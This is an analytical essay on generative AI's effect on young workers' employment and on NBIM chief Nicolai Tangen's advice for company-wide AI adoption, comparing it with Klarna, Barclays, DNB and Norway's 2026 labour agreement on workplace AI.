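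In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen made a similar comparison using payroll records and found a large effect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives their result as a 16% relative fall in employment for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives an earlier figure of 13% and notes that the fall remained after the researchers allowed for shocks to particular firms, so it wasn't just that young people happened to work for struggling employers. There was no such fall among senior staff in the same occupations.

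A 16% relative fall doesn't by itself show whether employment in the exposed group fell or grew. If employment in the comparison group grew by 5%, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 12%. If the comparison group grew by 20%, the exposed group would have grown slightly too.

The American and Norwegian findings can both be right. Facius and Iacono couldn't tell the effect in Norway apart from zero, which doesn't prove there was none, and their records end in March 2025. Employers in the two countries also faced different economic conditions and may have responded differently to the same technology. But because so many Norwegians were using AI, the Norwegian findings make it less likely that AI use by itself produces a fall as large as the American one.

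*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* summarises two studies that examine AI adoption itself rather than whole occupations, with different results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mostly because those firms hired fewer juniors rather than because more juniors left. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose research found no effect of chatbots on pay in Denmark, concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for the fall in early-career employment there.

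The first of these results looks a lot like NBIM's decision on climate staff. If AI mainly reduces hiring, a company can keep every employee and still have fewer openings for graduates, so layoff counts would not show the change.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which now has data up to mid-2026, updates its measure of each occupation's exposure to AI every quarter as the technology improves. The study found no sign that exposed occupations were losing young workers before generative AI reached workplaces. Once it did, the estimated effect on employment for workers under 30 turned negative, and it was largest in the periods ending in 2026.

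The pandemic complicates such comparisons. Young people in the less exposed occupations lost far more jobs during it, so their recovery could make the exposed occupations look worse even if AI had no effect. This is a serious problem for a three-year comparison that starts in 2021, but much less so for one from 2023 to 2026. AI agents also began to spread in the first half of 2026, and two quarters of data are too few to separate their effect from that of other changes that year.

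Even a firm estimate of the missing jobs would not answer Larsen's question of whether young people still learn the work somewhere. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that there is not yet evidence on where affected junior workers end up. Research on recessions gives some reason for concern. People who start work in a bad year often end up at different firms than they otherwise would have, and the effects on their skills and productivity can last.

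## Tangen's advice to business leaders

Tangen thinks any company can copy what NBIM has done. In November 2025 the host of the Feedforward Member Podcast asked him whether the same rule book would work in a company with hundreds of thousands of employees. "Totally," he said, adding that he would do exactly the same things there. Most of the steps are cheap to try. A company with competitors and impatient shareholders would find his advice on jobs harder to follow.

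### Start with the chief executive

Tangen says leaders have to use AI themselves first. "You need to force yourself," he told them in 2023, according to Thier, and he didn't accept age as an excuse. He became convinced after ChatGPT came out, when he interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI and other technology executives for NBIM's podcast. He now uses AI to prepare for his podcast interviews. Before talking to the head of a bank, he gives it his earlier conversations with the heads of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, gets back an outline, checks that he hasn't missed an obvious question, and shortens the outline.

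By June 2026 Tangen had become much sterner. Karlsson (2026) reports in *Han er topchef for verdens største investor* that he advised company boards to fire chief executives who don't understand AI. Boards have some reason to listen, because NBIM votes on nearly 100,000 proposals a year at shareholder meetings, although it does not appear to have made this a voting policy.

It is hard to see how a board would apply this test. Half of Tangen's staff write code with AI and he doesn't, but he presumably thinks he passes, so "understand" can't mean technical skill. A sensible version would require chief executives to know what the tools do well and badly, because they have to decide whether a project continues when the legal, finance or IT department wants to stop it. A board that set a stricter test could easily lose a good chief executive.

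### Repeat the message and train everyone

The leader also has to keep talking about AI. Tangen says a company needs "a total maniac at the top" who brings it up every time he gets the microphone. At Arendal he compared himself to a wasp that continuously irritates the staff, while his technology chief, Birgitte Bryne, preferred "tornado". The repetition is meant to keep AI projects from stalling. According to *Attacking on all sides*, the panel at Arendal thought many organisations had stalled after running pilot projects because nobody had made AI a priority or given it any urgency.

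The next step is compulsory training. NBIM developed seven half-hour sessions with an outside consultant, and staff scan a code at the end to show that they attended. This is the easiest of Tangen's steps to defend, because the sessions take only three and a half hours per person, or about 0.2% of a working year. If they make people 0.2% more productive, they make up for that time within a year. NBIM has since added a second stage, with one track for less technical people and another for the most advanced.

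The AI ambassadors, employees with extra training who help their colleagues, are a bigger commitment. NBIM had 40 of them in August 2025 and 50 by November, or one for every 14 employees. A company of 100,000 people would need about 7,000 to match that ratio. They matter because, as Bryne explained, staff often need three attempts to get past a problem, and someone working alone may give up after the first. Large technology companies train the ambassadors every week, which keeps them up to date, but a company that sells AI is a questionable choice for teaching people when not to use it.

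NBIM also holds events, including a hackathon where employees from several offices worked in small groups on specific tasks, with a technician to help them. To reward people who do well, Tangen presents their work at staff meetings and sends them to lecture at universities. He also reserves promotions for AI users.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies AI at work, is more doubtful about courses. He was a guest on Tangen's podcast in June 2025, and NBIM's *HIGHLIGHTS* lists why traditional training "may be missing the mark" as one of their topics. In SuperDataScience's *Wharton Prof Ethan Mollick on Why Your AI Strategy Is Already Obsolete*, he tells people to pick one of the big AI companies, "use their stuff a lot, and you'll figure it out". If he is right, NBIM's staff probably learn more from the hackathon and the ambassadors than from the modules. The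 modules would still help get reluctant people to open the program, which fits the rise in Claude usage after each session.

### Build the tools and win over compliance

Tangen's engineers build many of NBIM's tools themselves, which Oscar Hjelde calls "baking the cake internally". The main advantage is speed. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and NBIM's employees could use it the same evening. A central AI group coordinates projects so that one department can copy what worked in another. Tangen also has a dashboard that shows where the developers spend their time.

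This approach needs well-organized data. NBIM could connect Claude to daily trading records going back to 1998, while a company with records scattered across incompatible systems would have to sort them out first. Even working internally, NBIM rents the models from American companies and runs everything on one cloud provider, Amazon's AWS. In RTÉ's *Norway wealth fund CEO warns just using AI for job cuts risks backlash*, Tangen said he would welcome more choice but saw no European alternative at present.

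The compliance department, which makes sure a company follows the law and its own rules, can stop the company from adopting AI. Tangen said he had never before seen compliance have the power to kill a business. He argued that if a competitor becomes 50% more productive in two or three years, a company whose compliance staff said no to AI will go bankrupt. Even the chief executive can't overrule them, he said. He thinks they usually refuse because they don't understand the technology. NBIM therefore involves its compliance staff early. Anthropic shows the fund some of what it plans to release, so they can prepare before the launch.

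Tangen's bankruptcy argument depends on gains much larger than the roughly 15% that NBIM's staff had reported by then, and on competitors being unable to catch up later. His practical advice is good even if he exaggerates the danger. Releasing a new model to everyone on launch day is reckless unless somebody has checked the risks first.

Finally, NBIM asks employees what helped and looks at which tools they ignore. In one survey, programmers and developers reported the largest gains, as Tangen had expected.

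### Why he opposes targets for job cuts

Tangen advises other leaders not to set explicit targets for job cuts, because "you will just create a lot of resistance". In the March 2026 interview in Cyprus Mail, he said they should aim for market share and higher sales, profits and efficiency. A month later, he told Reuters that people have no reason to help make themselves unemployed.

This is a good argument, because employers depend on that help. Before an office job can be automated, someone has to explain how it works, including the exceptions that aren't in the manual. The people who know are the ones doing the job, and if they expect to lose it they can keep quiet. Mollick similarly says that workers hide how much they use AI because they fear lower pay or other bad consequences, and that employers should reward them for being open about it.

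Events at DNB, Norway's largest bank, suggest that the fear is reasonable. Olsen (2026) reports in *KI vil bare ta over mer og mer* that on 6 October management told staff that 400 of them would lose their jobs to AI by the end of the year. The bank had introduced AI as an aid. Morten Bakkelund, a union representative, said that the bank had gradually standardised more of its daily work, which made it easier to hand over to a robot. Employees elsewhere will presumably be more sceptical when their own managers tell them that AI is only there to help.

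Tangen's other reason is political. He wants companies and governments to use AI "to lift everybody up in a more social democratic manner", and fears a "total backlash" if people mainly associate it with layoffs. He may well be right, but the risk of a backlash gives an individual company little reason to avoid layoffs. A company that cuts 400 jobs keeps all the savings but shares the public anger with every other company that uses AI.

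The fund owns shares in about 7,200 companies, so a backlash would hurt it whichever one caused it. Tangen therefore has a much better reason to worry about layoffs than most of the chief executives he advises. NBIM's portfolio managers regularly ask companies how they are investing in AI, and those conversations would be a natural time to bring up layoffs.

### Not every company can gain market share

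A company can only gain market share if others lose it. Suppose ten companies each employ 100 people and sell 100 units a year. One of them becomes 20% more productive and follows Tangen's advice by keeping all its staff and selling 120 units. If customers still want only 1,000 units in total, the other nine now sell 880 between them and lay off the 20 people they no longer need.

If all ten become 20% more productive and customers still want 1,000 units, the industry needs far fewer people:

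1,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 833

So 167 of the 1,000 jobs would go, however generous each employer wanted to be. Employers could keep all 1,000 workers only if customers bought 1,200 units. Lower prices would increase sales, but perhaps not by enough. If wages are half of a company's costs, a 20% rise in output per worker lowers the cost of each unit by only about 8%, before paying for the AI. An 8% price cut would then have to raise sales by 20%.

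That can happen where people wanted much more of something than they could afford, as with NBIM's screening of news about every company it owns. It is much less likely in ordinary banking, because few people will open a second current account just because accounts get cheaper to run. A small country like Norway can also protect jobs by taking sales from foreign competitors, but at the expense of jobs abroad. Tangen's advice therefore works best for companies that adopt AI early or sell something people want much more of. For a whole industry with steady demand, it can delay job losses but not prevent them.

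### NBIM's own promise

NBIM can't gain market share itself, because it has one client, the Norwegian state, and doesn't compete for that client's business. It is also under little pressure to save on staff. Its internal management costs are about 0.023% of the fund's value, or roughly 5 billion kroner a year. Cutting them by a fifth would save about 1 billion kroner, or 0.005% of the fund. Tangen can afford to keep everyone, and his having done so is weak evidence that a bank with a worried board could do the same.

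His promise of no layoffs also seems to conflict with the warning that staff should get on board with AI or leave. The best way to reconcile them is to read the promise as covering jobs, not the people who hold them. A layoff eliminates a job because the employer no longer needs anyone to do it, whereas an employee dismissed for refusing AI would be replaced.

The distinction holds only if NBIM fills the job again. If it pushed out a reluctant user and then closed the post, that would effectively be a layoff. Tangen has also described technology rather differently to his board. When it pointed out that NBIM spends about $140,000 per employee on IT, he replied that the money was "instead of people", and that without it NBIM would need twice as many. He hasn't broken his promise, because that figure covers all of NBIM's IT and he was talking about people it never had to hire, but employees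 who heard both statements might reasonably want the promise in writing.

### Klarna and Barclays

The payments company Klarna tried the approach Tangen warns against. It froze hiring and said its AI chatbot could do the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered as a result. Klarna started hiring people again.

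This was less of a reversal than it sounds. A spokesperson told Rogelberg's magazine, Fortune, that Klarna was "very much still AI-first", would still not replace employees who left and was hiring freelance agents instead. Siemiatkowski also complained about quality, not resistance from staff. Klarna's experience therefore supports Tangen's view that saving money is a bad main goal, but not his explanation of why.

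Barclays is a harder case for him. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Barclays Bank to Cut about 5,000 Jobs amid AI Drive* (2026) reports that on 22 October the British bank announced cuts of about 5% of its workforce by the end of the year. The same day, the bank reported a 13% rise in quarterly profit, mostly because of its equities business. Barclays evidently saw no need to choose between growing and cutting jobs. It is too early to know whether it will regret the cuts, as Klarna partly did. The bank attributed them to "organizational simplification" as well as AI, so some of the jobs might have gone anyway.

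A better reason to avoid targets is that employers who set one for job cuts before they know whether an AI project works will often get rid of people they still need. In an IBM survey from spring 2025, 2,000 chief executives said that only about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the promised return and 16% had spread across the whole company. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the success rate may be much higher now. But 64% of the chief executives also said they were investing because they feared falling behind. Tangen's speeches encourage that fear, which can get a company started but is a poor way to choose projects.

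### Norway's agreement on AI at work

On 2 October 2026, four days before DNB announced its cuts, the Norwegian government signed an agreement on AI with the country's eight main labour-market organisations. LO, Unio, Akademikerne and YS represent employees, and NHO, KS, Virke and Spekter employers. Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026) reports that the agreement runs until the end of 2029. The parties want companies to adopt AI and become more productive, but they also want employees to take part in the decisions and share the benefits. They promise to cooperate on training and on preventing AI from shutting people out of work.

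Tangen could support nearly all of these aims, but his approach differs from the agreement in who decides. He decided that everyone at NBIM would use AI, and asks them afterwards what helped. Under the agreement, employees and their unions should have a say while the employer is still introducing AI. Stian Bragtvedt, who researches AI at work, told Håbrekke (2026), in *Spillereglene i norsk arbeidsliv må gjelde for tek-gigantene òg*, that employees' influence and expertise are decisive in making AI work in the workplace. *Kunstig intelligens i arbeidslivet* (2024), by the finance workers' union Finansforbundet, similarly argues that involving staff makes the tools better and makes people more likely to use them.

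In 1975, LO and Norway's employers' federation signed the world's first agreement of this kind on computer systems, according to *Kina har en plan for KI og arbeidstakerne* (Maugesten, 2026). It required companies to inform employees about new systems and gave employees the right to take part in introducing them. The agreement still applies, but the writer Hilde Nagell called it "more or less dead" this spring, and few workplaces still have a union representative for computer systems. The new agreement could also end up having little effect. It is a letter of intent, and LO's deputy leader, Henriette Jevnaker, said it was too early to name any concrete measures.

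Some employers already fall short of this principle. *Tripartite “superpower” to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life* (Bevanger, 2026) cites a June survey by Akademikerne in which one in four people with higher education said their employer did not involve union representatives when introducing AI. DNB's management did inform the unions, which told it clearly that they supported neither the extent of the AI use nor the size of the cuts, but according to Bakkelund, management chose not to listen.

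None of the unions appears to have commented publicly on Tangen's method. They would probably like the training, the promise of no layoffs and the fact that half his staff can build their own tools, which gives those employees more influence over AI than many formal consultations would. They would have more trouble with the requirement to use AI. The Why Not Lab's *Samstyring av KI på arbeidsplassen*, a guide for union representatives and employers, has 27 questions for them to work through together, on subjects including privacy, risks and the right to complain. NBIM's staff can tell Tangen which tool is useless, but they have no say in whether to use AI at all.

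Tangen's way is faster and has worked well at getting people to use AI, but it depends heavily on the chief executive being right. He told the podcast that he and some of the cleverest people he knows had recorded their predictions for the coming year, and that about 80% turned out wrong. He concluded that companies should be fast and agile. But a leader who is wrong that often also needs people who can stop him. In the same interview, Tangen said that when people say no to him, "it doesn't register in my head". He was advising managers on how to win over a sceptical boss.
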